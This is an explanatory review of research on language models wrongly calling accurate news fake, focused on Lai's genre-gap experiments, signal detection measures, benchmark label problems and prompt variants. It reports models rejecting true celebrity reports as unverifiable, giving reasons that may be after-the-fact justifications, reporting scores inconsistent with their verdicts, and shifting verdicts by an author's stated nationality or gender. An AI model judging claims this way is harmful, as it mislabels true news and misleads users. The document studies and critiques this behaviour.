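# Prompt framing against unwarranted suspicion in language models: verifiability reminders, claim extraction and expert roles

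## What does it mean for a model to be too suspicious, and how is it measured?

People increasingly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to judge whether news is true. The models sometimes accept false reports and sometimes reject accurate ones. Some of these rejections depend on a report's subject, genre or source more than its facts. Unwarranted suspicion means rejecting or doubting accurate content for reasons like these, which do not bear on its truth. The term describes a pattern in a model's verdicts without implying an inner attitude.

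The simplest remedy is to reword the prompt, the instruction given to the model along with the text. A verifiability reminder tells the model that the subject can be checked and that it should not doubt a report merely because of its subject. A claim-first prompt instructs the model to identify the specific factual claims and judge only those. An expert-role prompt gives the model the role of a specialist, such as a fact-checker of entertainment journalism. People use prompts because they require no training and no access to the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training, so anyone with an account can try a new one in a minute. Testing whether it worked takes longer, and the result depends a good deal on what the tester measures.

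### The task

Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, compared all three kinds of prompt on a simple task. The model receives only the text of one news article, with no web search, publisher's name or other background. It returns a verdict of "real" or "fake", a credibility score between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence reason. The correct answers come from a benchmark of labelled articles. The set-up resembles a platform's quick first screening more than the work of a human fact-checker, who would also call sources.

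A model often has good reason to doubt an article, even with so little information. The article may contradict itself, give an impossible date, or conflict with a well-established fact. But the model is too suspicious if it rejects an accurate report of a divorce because divorces are private or because the writing sounds excited.

Unequal error rates between genres do not by themselves prove a defect in the model, because genre carries information. If celebrity stories are false more often than court reports, a perfectly rational judge would start with less confidence in them and wrongly reject more of the true ones. But this justifies only a somewhat lower starting estimate, not the idea that nobody can check a claim about a marriage.

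A model can wrongly reject a correct claim without being too suspicious. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models audit an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, then sorted the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct ones. When every review was labelled with its restaurant's name, about half of the wrong rejections treated a recommendation as wrong because the reviews didn't positively confirm it. Nearly all the others cited real contrary evidence but weighed it badly. A count of wrong rejections includes both kinds, so it probably overstates unwarranted suspicion. The models' stated reasons help separate the two, although those reasons may not be what produced the verdicts.

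### "False" and "I cannot confirm this"

A model without search usually cannot verify whether two actors separated last week. The accurate answer would be that the text alone is not enough to tell. Lai's task does not offer that answer, so "fake" has to cover both "there is reason to think this is false" and "nothing available confirms this".

Commercial chatbots have also treated events they had no information about as false, even when nothing forced them to. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes a test in which *Wired* asked chatbots about the United States' capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours after the raid, ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." The version *Wired* used had training data only up to September 2024, so it had no grounds to deny the event. Two days after the raid, the Review's researchers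 asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly.

Systems that check claims against documents often add a third verdict to "supported" and "refuted". *LLMpedia* (2026), which writes out a language model's encyclopedic knowledge and then checks it, uses "insufficient". Its checking prompt allows "refuted" only when the evidence positively contradicts the claim. Without that rule, according to the project's documentation, a naive judge treats a lack of evidence as contradiction and overcounts false claims.

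A third option, abstaining, complicates measurement. A model can look careful by declining every hard case, so evaluations have to report coverage, the share of cases it decides, alongside its error rate on those cases. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which large models tended to give wrong answers instead of abstaining when they had insufficient material. Abstentions can also come from other parts of a system. In the system that *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines, a validation rule withdraws verdicts that cannot be traced to a passage. The model appeared to refute too few claims partly because this rule withdrew refutations it had made.

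### Counting the errors

When a model can only call an article real or fake, two rates describe its behavior. Recall is the share of fake articles that it calls fake, and the false-positive rate is the share of real articles that it calls fake. A user who sees a warning label also wants to know how often such labels are right. Precision measures this as the share of articles called fake that are fake.

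Precision depends heavily on how common fakes are. Lai measured a recall of 51.3% and a false-positive rate of 17.5% for the model DeepSeek-V3.2 on entertainment articles, though in separate experiments, so the pairing is approximate. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 articles were fake, the model would catch about 51 of them and wrongly flag about 158 of the 900 real ones. Only about a quarter of its roughly 209 warnings would be right. That share would rise to about three quarters if half of the articles were fake and fall to about 3% if one in a hundred were.

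Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model is too suspicious. The model in the example gets 79% of its verdicts right, while a program that always answered "real" would get 90%.

False warnings also do harm beyond the article that receives them. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI fact checks that labelled true statements false lowered people's belief in true news. Since most of the news people see is true, even a modest false-positive rate mislabels a lot of it.

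To find out whether a model treats one genre worse than another, one compares two groups of real articles:

gap = false-positive rate on entertainment news − false-positive rate on hard news

Hard news means politics, crime and other public affairs. A gap of zero means that a model is equally likely to reject real articles of both kinds; Lai found gaps of about nine and ten percentage points in two of four models. Accuracy can hide such a gap completely. For example, two models might each check 900 real articles, 800 of them hard news and 100 entertainment. The first wrongly rejects 7% of each group, or 63 articles in total. The second also rejects 63, but these are 5% of the hard news (40 articles) and 23% of the entertainment (23 articles). If both models catch the same number of fakes, their accuracy is identical, yet the second rejects real entertainment articles more than four times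 as often as real hard news.

### Sensitivity and threshold

If a new prompt lowers the false-positive rate, the model may have become better at telling real from fake, or it may just label items "fake" less often, whether they are real or not. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, distinguishes between these two possibilities.

The theory assumes that each article gives the judge some amount of evidence of fakery. Fake articles give more on average, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves side by side. The judge says "fake" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves. The threshold, or criterion, written c, is where the cut-off lies relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas,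 which in terms of fake news read:

d' = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −[z(recall) + z(false-positive rate)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the centre: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) about −0.84. A d' of zero means that the judge cannot tell the groups apart. A positive c means that it needs extra evidence before it says "fake", and a negative c that it says so readily. (Research on human readers often reverses the roles. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, a false alarm is a piece of misinformation that somebody takes for true.)

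*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) illustrates what the formulas measure with two imaginary studies. In the first, people accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news. In the second, they accept 80% and 50%. Both studies have a difference of 30 points and a d' of 0.84. But c is −0.42 in the first, where people doubt half of all true news, and +0.42 in the second, where they believe half of all false news. Across the 67 experimental articles that Pfänder and Altay pooled, real readers leaned slightly towards doubt, although three articles that sampled headlines automatically as outlets published them found the opposite.

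DeepSeek-V3.2's two rates give a d' of 0.97 and a c of +0.45, so overall the model leans toward calling articles real. It misses half of the fakes and still rejects more than one in six real entertainment articles, mainly because it separates real from fake poorly. Detecting suspicion of a genre therefore requires checking whether the threshold for calling an article fake is lower for that genre than for others, rather than whether c is negative. This comparison needs fake articles from both genres, because a gap in false-positive rates alone cannot show a difference in threshold.

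The table shows two ways a new prompt could halve this model's false-positive rate, again with 100 fakes among 1,000 articles.

| | False-positive rate | Recall | d' | c | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 17.5% | 51.3% | 0.97 | 0.45 | 79% | 25% |
| New prompt, only the threshold moves | 8.75% | 34.9% | 0.97 | 0.87 | 86% | 31% |
| New prompt, recall stays the same | 8.75% | 51.3% | 1.39 | 0.66 | 87% | 39% |

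In the middle row, the model is no better at telling true from false. It is only less likely to say "fake", and it now misses 65 fakes instead of 49, but its accuracy still rises by six points. Testing the prompt only on real articles would show the same success in both cases.

A pure threshold change can still be useful. In the middle row, the model misses about 16 more fakes but makes 79 fewer false accusations, which is an improvement unless a missed fake is at least roughly five times as harmful as a false accusation. But the change doesn't make the model better at judging, and users should know whether they are getting better judgment or only a different threshold.

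Threshold changes seem to be the more common kind. In the restaurant audits, Chen and colleagues attached increasingly elaborate accounts of how the assistant had checked its work. With the reviews unlabelled, the auditing models' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, and wrong rejections of correct recommendations rose from 39% to 60%. Sensitivity did not fall (d' was 2.42 without an account and 2.68 with the most elaborate one), but the threshold, c, dropped from −0.94 to −1.58. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, also mainly moves the threshold.

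Prompt wording alone can shift a model's threshold. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and varied one sentence that stated how many of the texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the threshold, c, by 1.19 on average and sensitivity, d', by only 0.14. Including such a sentence at all moved c by 0.42. Many of these models were near chance at the task, so the result may not carry over to judgments they make well. Still, it supports Laubrock's conclusion that a threshold is a property of a model and its prompt together.

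Research on human readers has had the same problem. Bad News is a browser game that teaches players misinformation techniques by having them spread misinformation. Early evaluations found that players trusted fake headlines less afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a re-analysis of those data, which found that in all but two cases players had become warier of headlines in general and no better at telling true from false. The paper's own experiment revisited one of the two exceptions with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets of headlines used before and after the game. Neither the participants' ability to tell true from false nor their general wariness changed significantly.

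Dong and colleagues moved a model's threshold more directly than prompting does, first by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it ran, and also by training a model to imitate a copy of itself altered in this way. Neither method significantly changed sensitivity. Customers of closed commercial systems lack the access to the model's internals that both methods require, so they have to rely on the prompt. A fair test of a prompt needs fake articles as well as real ones.

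## Which true reports do models disbelieve, and why?

Lai found the genre gaps by testing four leading models of early 2026 on 1,800 real articles, with the same neutral prompt for every model. The articles came from GossipCop, the celebrity-news half of a public research collection called FakeNewsNet. Lai sorted them into 1,421 pieces of entertainment gossip and 379 of hard news.

| Model | Real gossip called fake | Real hard news called fake | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
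|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% (249 articles) | 7.4% (28 articles) | 10.1 (6.8 to 13.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% (297 articles) | 12.1% (46 articles) | 8.8 (4.9 to 12.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 (−1.2 to 1.5) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 (−0.8 to 1.2) |

DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected real gossip 2.4 times as often as real hard news. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the ratio was 1.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rejected almost nothing. They probably don't share the same bias against gossip, although rates near zero leave little room for a gap. DeepSeek's two rates lie about half a standard deviation apart on the normal curve of signal detection theory. An equal shift would have given Claude a gap of about three points and Gemini a gap of about two, but the intervals for their gaps extend only to 1.5 and 1.2 points.

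Not every model doubts gossip more than hard news. Lai measured recall only for DeepSeek, so this difference doesn't show that Claude and Gemini are better judges.

DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 both rejected the same 135 gossip articles. If their errors were unrelated, they would have shared about 52 by chance, so both models seem prone to doubt certain articles. But GPT-5.2 accepted nearly half of the gossip articles that DeepSeek rejected, and DeepSeek accepted more than half of those that GPT-5.2 rejected. The articles alone would not easily explain so much disagreement between two strong models.

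The credibility scores are of limited help because DeepSeek's don't fit its verdicts. GPT-5.2 gave real gossip an average of 0.785 out of 1 and real hard news 0.848, which is consistent with its verdicts. DeepSeek's averages were 0.940 and 0.951. For its gossip average to be that high, the articles it called fake must have averaged at least about 0.66, even if all the others scored 1. That is too high for articles a model considers fake. DeepSeek may sometimes have reported its confidence in the verdict instead of the article's credibility.

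Lai's examples of "hard news" and gossip both feature famous people. The hard news includes new Oscars rules to prevent another envelope mix-up, the toxicology report on the musician Prince and an arrest warrant for the actor Rose McGowan. The gossip includes Katy Perry and Orlando Bloom on holiday in the Maldives and Brooke Burke filing for divorce. The experiment therefore compares sober coverage of official proceedings with excited coverage of celebrities' private lives, and even these categories overlap, since a divorce filing is a court record.

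DeepSeek itself sorted the articles into hard news and gossip, using instructions that described hard news as factual and neutral and gossip as exaggerated and emotionally vivid. This is a bit circular, because DeepSeek labelled articles it found exaggerated as gossip and then judged whether they were real. Two human coders checked a sample of 400 articles, and their agreed labels matched DeepSeek's in 93% of cases. GPT-5.2 did not sort the articles and still shows a gap almost as large, so the circularity may inflate DeepSeek's gap but is unlikely to have created it.

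### What counts as real in GossipCop

Nobody checked the real celebrity articles in *FakeNewsNet* one by one (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018). GossipCop, a fact-checking website, scored celebrity stories from 0 (fake) to 10 (real). Almost 90% of its stories scored below 5, because the site mainly existed to expose false ones, so it could not supply many true articles. Shu and colleagues therefore collected articles from E! Online, an entertainment news site they considered trustworthy, and counted them all as real.

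This helps Lai's comparison because, if both genres come from the same publisher, a difference between outlets cannot explain the gap. But it also means some "real" articles may be false, and false ones are probably more common in gossip about relationships than in reports of arrests. A model that rejected those articles would be right, but Lai would count the rejection as an error.

Label errors could shrink the gap without removing it. Suppose that all the hard news is accurate, that DeepSeek rejects accurate gossip at the same 7.4% rate as hard news, and that it catches 51.3% of false gossip, the recall Lai measured on GossipCop's fakes. About 23% of E! Online's gossip articles would then have to be false for DeepSeek to reject 17.5% of them overall. Even if DeepSeek caught every false story, 11% would have to be false. An established outlet surely gets some gossip wrong, but one story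 in four is hard to believe.

The fake articles have messier labels. GossipCop did not link to the stories it debunked, so Shu and colleagues searched for them on Google and in a web archive. GossipCop's headlines usually stated the correction, as in "Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring, Despite Report". Their software deleted the negative words from each headline and searched for the rest, which can easily return the wrong article.

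The GossipCop collection sometimes labels true articles as unreliable. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) describes one that reported celebrities' reactions to a terrorist attack in New York and included the original tweets. A model that correctly calls such an article real is marked wrong, which lowers its measured recall, so DeepSeek's true recall may be somewhat higher than 51.3%.

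Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that weighs only individual words on FakeNewsNet's headlines. It reached about 78% accuracy, compared with 81% for a much larger language model that was also given the articles. The words that most strongly predicted "unreliable" were mostly names, including "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", while "season" and "awards" predicted "reliable". In this collection, a name like Brad Pitt's is evidence that a story is fake, because fact-checkers tend to pick sensational stories about famous couples. We can infer little from this pattern about celebrity news elsewhere.

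A language model could have learned that pattern, or the articles themselves, in training. The articles' web addresses have been public since 2018, and *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts FakeNewsNet among the older benchmarks that models have likely seen and may solve from memory. Exposure appears to vary between models. *DCR* (2025) estimates earlier exposure to material related to LIAR2, a similar fake-news benchmark, at 57% for the mid-sized model Qwen2.5-7B and zero for the smallest model in the same family. Nobody seems to have made such an estimate for GossipCop and Lai's four models.

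Exposure to the articles or their labels could lower or raise the rate at which models reject real articles. A model that remembered them would rarely reject real ones, which might be why Claude and Gemini stay near 1%. But if a model had learned only to associate celebrity couples with the label "fake", it would reject too many.

Memory alone could produce the genre gap, without any distrust of gossip. News outlets everywhere covered Prince's death, so a model's web training data probably includes the toxicology findings many times. Far fewer pages mention a holiday in the Maldives. If a model accepts what it recognises and doubts what it doesn't, it will reject more gossip. Such doubt makes sense for an event so large that the training data should include it, but makes little sense for a holiday, which could easily have happened without leaving much trace there.

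Xu and colleagues replace the names in a claim and its evidence with invented ones and count how often the verdict changes. Doing the same to Lai's articles would keep a model from using most of what it remembers about both genres. If the gap then closed, memory would be the likely cause. The test would be imperfect, since a model might find any article about an unknown "celebrity" odd, but it would provide better evidence than the existing data.

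### Is it the writing style?

Gossip articles often use excited language, which a model might treat as a sign that the story is fake. Lai tested this by having DeepSeek rewrite 50 real gossip articles as hard news while keeping the facts. All four models then judged both versions.

| Model | Originals called fake | Rewrites called fake | Changed from fake to real | Changed from real to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
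| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0 | 1 |

No model rejected fewer articles after the rewriting, and GPT-5.2 rejected more. GPT-5.2 called both versions of one report about the Kardashian family's legal filings fake. Lai concludes that style alone does not explain the gap.

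That reading is reasonable, but the test is too small to provide strong evidence for it. DeepSeek rejected 10% of the rewrites, with a 95% interval from 4.3% to 21.4%. That interval contains both its rate for gossip in the main experiment (17.5%) and its rate for hard news (7.4%), so sober writing could remove the whole gap or change nothing. GPT-5.2's split of seven new rejections against two corrections would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The rewriting may not have caused any of DeepSeek's three corrections. When Lai later reran the same prompt on the gossip that DeepSeek had rejected, 38% of the verdicts changed even though the stories had not been rewritten.

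The rewriting also changed more than the style. It shortened the average article by 40%, from 231 words to 139, and kept only about half of the names of people, places and organisations, which make a report look checkable. If a calmer tone made the models less suspicious and the missing details made them more suspicious, the two effects could have cancelled out. Lai checked ten of the rewrites by hand and found that nine kept the key facts well enough for the comparison. The results may also be distorted because a machine wrote the rewrites. Lai cites earlier research in which fake-news detectors tended to reject real news once a language model had paraphrased it.

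Other evidence suggests that tone does matter, at least for smaller models. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a language model rewrite news articles from three collections, including GossipCop, in a positive, negative or neutral tone. They told it not to change any facts or shorten or expand the text. If it followed these instructions, the rewrites avoid the main problem with Lai's. Detectors tended to classify the neutral versions as real and the emotional ones as fake.

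Tahmasebi and colleagues tested classifiers trained to detect fake news and two general models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the ones Lai used. Larger models may depend less on tone, but given both studies, style remains a plausible explanation for part of the gap. Settling the question would require several hundred rewrites that change the tone but keep the length and names, and a second set that cuts the length but keeps the tone.

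### The reasons models gave

Lai also read the one-sentence reasons that DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 gave for 85 wrong rejections of gossip and sorted them by type of objection.

In 29 cases (34.1%) the model doubted stories about private life, such as romances, family quarrels and injuries, because no official record would confirm them. It treated such stories as impossible to check, although reporters routinely confirm them through interviews, representatives or court papers. In another 21 cases (24.7%) the model distrusted entertainment journalism as a source, whatever it reported. Six cases (7.1%) showed both patterns, and the remaining 29 (34.1%) fitted neither pattern clearly. The mix was similar for the two models, although GPT-5.2 contributed only 25 cases.

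Lai connects the second pattern to an old ranking within journalism, which treats political and crime reporting as serious and celebrity news as frivolous. On this view, models have learned the ranking from people and now apply it when judging whether a story is true. This is plausible and fits the reasons models give, but those reasons would also fit a model that failed to recognise a story and then gave a respectable-sounding reason for doubting it.

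The percentages are not very reliable. One analyst did the coding, after a keyword search suggested labels. The cases were a convenience sample: 30 DeepSeek errors that the expert-role prompt later corrected, 30 that it did not, and 25 errors that GPT-5.2 kept making. Lai calls the results suggestive patterns and does not claim that they describe all the wrong rejections.

A larger gap is the lack of a comparison group. DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 also made 74 wrong rejections of hard news (28 and 46), but nobody coded the reasons given for those. If "this cannot be verified" appeared just as often among them, it would be the models' standard reason for any rejection and could not explain why they do worse on gossip.

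Lai's prompt asked for the verdict first, then the score, then the reason. Unless a model had reasoned privately beforehand, it produced the reason after answering "fake", so the reason may be a justification for the verdict rather than its cause.

A model's suspicion is sometimes partly justified. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) asked eight human experts and one AI system whether examples from 29 collections of claims contained enough information to judge them. All nine found that at least half of the claims were impossible to assess properly without a search. Examples from collections of longer texts more often contained enough information, so Lai's whole articles may be easier to judge, although the paper did not examine GossipCop. The model errs when it treats a claim it cannot check as one that nobody can check, and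 then as fake.

Allowing a third answer, "ambiguous", might prevent some of these errors. Xu and colleagues' benchmark includes this option, and it is often correct. For 3,698 of 4,392 claims, human reviewers agreed that evidence from three or more days before the event did not settle the matter. The more capable models often recognised this. Lai's models did not have this option when judging gossip.

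### Who is speaking

Changing one factor while keeping the text the same gives stronger evidence of a cause. Several studies have changed only the stated author, and their results conflict.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten descriptions of its author, giving 192,000 ratings. When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writing model and rating model. Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.18% overall and 24.43% on international politics. On international politics, agreement also fell by 14.22% for Grok 2 and by 2.64%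 for o3-mini. Mistral's fall of 4.51% was not statistically significant.

These ratings measure agreement with opinions, not belief in news reports. One example also suggests that "distrust of Chinese authors" is too simple a description. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should follow the official position that Taiwan belongs to China, so the model seems to have applied a rule about what such an author ought to say. On the war in Gaza, where that rule has no bearing, its agreement was slightly higher (by 1.17%) with supposedly Chinese authors than with no author, an effect that also has nothing to do with the merits of the text.

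*Unequal Verdicts* comes closer to Lai's task, because its models had to judge political statements true or false. The experiment used 8,243 statements that fact-checkers had rated, and changed only the gender in the speaker's job title, as in "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman". Six fairly small models judged all three versions. The share of statements whose verdict differed between versions ranged from 9.8% for Qwen-3 14B to 35.1% for Llama-3.2 3B.

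Much of the inconsistency in those figures may be noise. The models ran on settings that include some randomness, and the experiment did not measure how often a verdict changed when the same version ran twice. Llama-3.2 3B changed its verdict on 23% to 24% of statements between any two versions. Random variation would produce that pattern, because it doesn't depend on which words changed.

For GPT-4.1 Mini, the neutral title produced a different verdict from the other two in 7.4% of statements, compared with 3.0% for the male title and 3.5% for the female title. Chance alone would have made these rates roughly equal, so it doesn't explain all of the differences. The paper suggests that safety training makes the model more careful when a prompt mentions gender. A simpler possibility is that "Male Judge" and "Female Judge" are both unusual phrases, and that this affects the verdict.

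Consistent gender bias was small, and its direction varied by model. Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B called statements false slightly more often when the speaker was a man. Phi-4 14B and Qwen-3 14B were very slightly biased against women, and GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant bias. Across these models, switching between the male and female titles changed recall and the false-positive rate by at most about three percentage points, which is about a third the size of Lai's genre gaps.

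In a third experiment, labels hardly affected the models' ratings. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed online comments to 505 people and to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. Each comment was labelled as written by a human, by an AI, or by one with help from the other, or had no label. People rated the flawed comments at 3.35 out of 5 for logical accuracy when they were labelled as human, 2.53 when labelled as AI and 2.40 without a label. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels after correction for multiple comparisons.

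Nahar and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to sources depends on the task and the model. The task seems the likelier explanation here. A model can identify a fallacy from the comment itself, without the source label, and the fallacy experiment deliberately avoided divisive subjects. Germani and Spitale chose divisive subjects and asked models whether they agreed, so a label could influence the answer much more. Judging a claim true or false without a search falls somewhere between these two tasks. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them cannot show whether the task or the model matters more.

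How sceptical a model is on one task also seems to be a poor guide to how sceptical it will be on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave sound comments an average rating of 2.85, the lowest of the three models, while Claude Opus 4.6, a different model from the same family, accepted nearly every real article in Lai's experiment.

### When doubting the source is rational

Some suspicion of sources is good judgment. In a review of research on human learning, *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) explains that psychologists distinguish between doubting a source's competence and doubting its motives. A source may not know the truth, or it may know it and have a reason to say something else. Motives involve the speaker's intentions, such as wanting to help the listener or to profit, and the incentives of the situation.

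Probability theory shows how large the discount should be. What counts is how much likelier the source is to make a claim when it is true than when it is false:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × (chance of the claim if true ÷ chance of the claim if false)

A reader is right to give a manufacturer's praise of its own product less weight than an independent tester's. The manufacturer might praise the product 95% of the time if it is good and 90% of the time if it is bad. The ratio of these rates is barely above 1, so if the product is as likely to be good as bad, the praise raises the probability that it is good from 50% to only 51%. A tester who praises 80% of good products and 10% of bad ones has a ratio of 8, and the same praise from that tester raises the probability to 89%.

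Language models can take a source's motives into account to some extent. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues adapted controlled experiments from cognitive science and found that language models discounted biased sources much as people do, and in line with rational models of learning. With real sponsored adverts, the language models' judgements fit the rational models considerably less well, partly because other information in the adverts distracted them. An instruction that drew attention to intentions and incentives brought their judgements much closer to the rational answer.

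The formula also helps distinguish reasonable doubt from unwarranted doubt. The gender in a job title isn't evidence that the speaker would gain from lying, so it should not affect the verdict. A Chinese citizen who publicly supports Taiwan's independence takes a risk. If motives matter in that case, they make the statement more likely to be sincere, so DeepSeek Reasoner's drop to 0% is in the wrong direction.

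Entertainment news is a harder case because somewhat lower confidence in gossip is fair. Celebrity outlets earn money from attention, and an exciting rumour attracts attention whether or not it is true. But Lai's models were not given publishers' names, and according to Shu and colleagues, the gossip and the hard news came from the same website. The models could only discount the whole genre, which is too crude because the same kind of article can report a divorce filing, which deserves a lot of weight, or a publicist's denial of a break-up, which deserves little because the publicist would probably issue it whether or not it was true.

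## What happened when the three prompts were tried on the same articles?

Lai's third experiment tested whether rewording the prompt would stop DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 from rejecting so much real gossip. Lai wrote four alternatives to the neutral prompt and tried them on small samples. Only the expert-role prompt went on to a larger test, and only on DeepSeek, where it corrected about half of the errors it could have. There is much less evidence on the verifiability reminder and the claim-first prompt.

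### The five prompts

All five prompts use the reply format of Lai's earlier experiments. Only the instruction above the article changes.

The baseline prompt, P0, asks the model to read the article and decide whether it is real or fake. The verifiability reminder, P1, keeps that request and adds that celebrity events can often be checked in public records, official statements, social media and credible news sources. It also tells the model not to treat a topic as unverifiable "simply because it concerns personal or celebrity matters". Lai included the reminder because models may assume that entertainment is harder to check than other subjects.

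The claim-first prompt, P2, also starts from the baseline request. It tells the model to identify the "specific, verifiable factual claims", such as names, dates and events, and then assess only whether they are accurate. Lai wanted to keep the model from relying on an overall impression based on genre or writing style. P3 combines the reminder with the claim-first instruction to test whether they work better together.

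The expert-role prompt, P4, replaces the baseline request. It begins "You are a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism" and asks the model to assess the article's factual accuracy "based solely on its specific claims". Lai expected a specialist's perspective to make the model less suspicious of the article's style.

| Prompt | Instruction asks "real or fake" | Reminder that the subject can be checked | Instruction to judge specific claims | Expert role |
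|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Yes | No | No | No |
| P1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| P2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| P3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| P4 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

P0 to P3 cover every combination of the reminder and the claim instruction, so a large enough experiment could measure the effect of each. P4 differs from the baseline in three columns, which makes its result harder to interpret.

### The pilots

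Lai first screened the prompts in two pilots. The DeepSeek pilot used 37 of the 249 real gossip articles that DeepSeek had rejected in the first experiment, and the GPT-5.2 pilot used 44 articles. Lai doesn't explain how the 44 were chosen, but each sample is about 15% of the gossip that the model had rejected, so Lai probably drew both in the same way. Lai did not try the new prompts on Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, which had rejected only about 21 and 14 gossip articles and so left little to correct.

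Under the baseline prompt, GPT-5.2 called 33 of its 44 articles fake. It correctly called the other 11 real, so a new prompt could only cause reversals on those, changing "real" to "fake".

| Prompt | Corrections out of 33 | Correction rate (95% interval) | Reversals | Total called fake, out of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, reminder | 2 | 6.1% (1.7 to 19.6) | 8 | 39 |
| P2, claim-first | 0 | 0% (0 to 10.4) | 3 | 36 |
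| P3, both | 1 | 3.0% (0.5 to 15.3) | 7 | 39 |
| P4, expert role | 3 | 9.1% (3.2 to 23.6) | 7 | 37 |

GPT-5.2 rejected more real articles under each new prompt than under the baseline. P1 reversed eight of the baseline's 11 correct verdicts. The new prompts may not have caused all the reversals, however. If Lai did draw the sample from earlier rejections, GPT-5.2 had already called those 11 articles fake once, and it might have called some of them fake again under the baseline prompt. The numbers are also small. Even for P3, with seven reversals and one correction, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

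The pilot doesn't show which prompt is best either. P4 made the most corrections, but only one more than P1. P2 did best on the total number of articles called fake, mainly because it changed so few verdicts.

The two prompts containing the reminder produced eight and seven reversals, compared with three for the claim-first prompt alone. Eleven articles are too few to tell whether that difference is real, but if it is, the reminder made GPT-5.2 more suspicious of celebrity news, which is the opposite of what it was meant to do.

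The pilot makes a large benefit unlikely. The highest upper limit in the table is 23.6%, so none of these prompts, in this form, is likely to correct even a third of GPT-5.2's wrong rejections.

Lai provides no such table for DeepSeek. The paper states that P4 "clearly outperforms" the other prompts in DeepSeek's pilot but gives no correction or reversal counts for any prompt. The reminder might have corrected almost none of DeepSeek's errors, or it might have corrected a third of them and still come second to P4.

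### The confirmatory test

For the larger test, Lai ran P0 and P4 on all 249 real gossip articles that DeepSeek had originally rejected. Both prompts ran in the same session, because a commercial model's answers can drift over time. When Lai reran P0, DeepSeek accepted 94 of the articles. It still rejected 155, and only these could count as corrections:

correction rate = articles called fake under P0 and real under P4 ÷ articles called fake under P0

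With P4, DeepSeek accepted 77 of the 155 articles, a correction rate of 49.7% (95% interval 41.9% to 57.5%). Lai was right to run the baseline again, because comparing P4 with the old verdicts would have credited the new prompt with changes that happen without any rewording.

The test is not fully independent of the pilot, because the 249 articles include the 37 that Lai used to choose P4. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains this problem, called the winner's curse. Even equally good prompts get different scores on a limited sample by chance, and the one with the highest score has usually been lucky. For example, if four prompts each truly corrected 30% of errors, the best of them on 37 articles would score about 38% on average, assuming their scores varied independently.

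The overlap can't explain most of P4's result, though. Even if all 37 pilot articles were among the 155 and P4 corrected every one, leaving them out would still give 40 corrections in 118 articles, or 34%. The overlap probably had a much smaller effect than in this worst case.

A cleaner design would choose the winner on one set of articles and test it on another. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) does this and also varies how the winner is chosen. It applies 72 selection rules to the same pool of prompts, redraws the examples used for selection 200 times, and compares each winner with the original prompt on separate test data. The rules differ in, for example, which statistic decides the winner and how they break ties. Lai made the choice once, on one small sample per model, and did not publish the rule.

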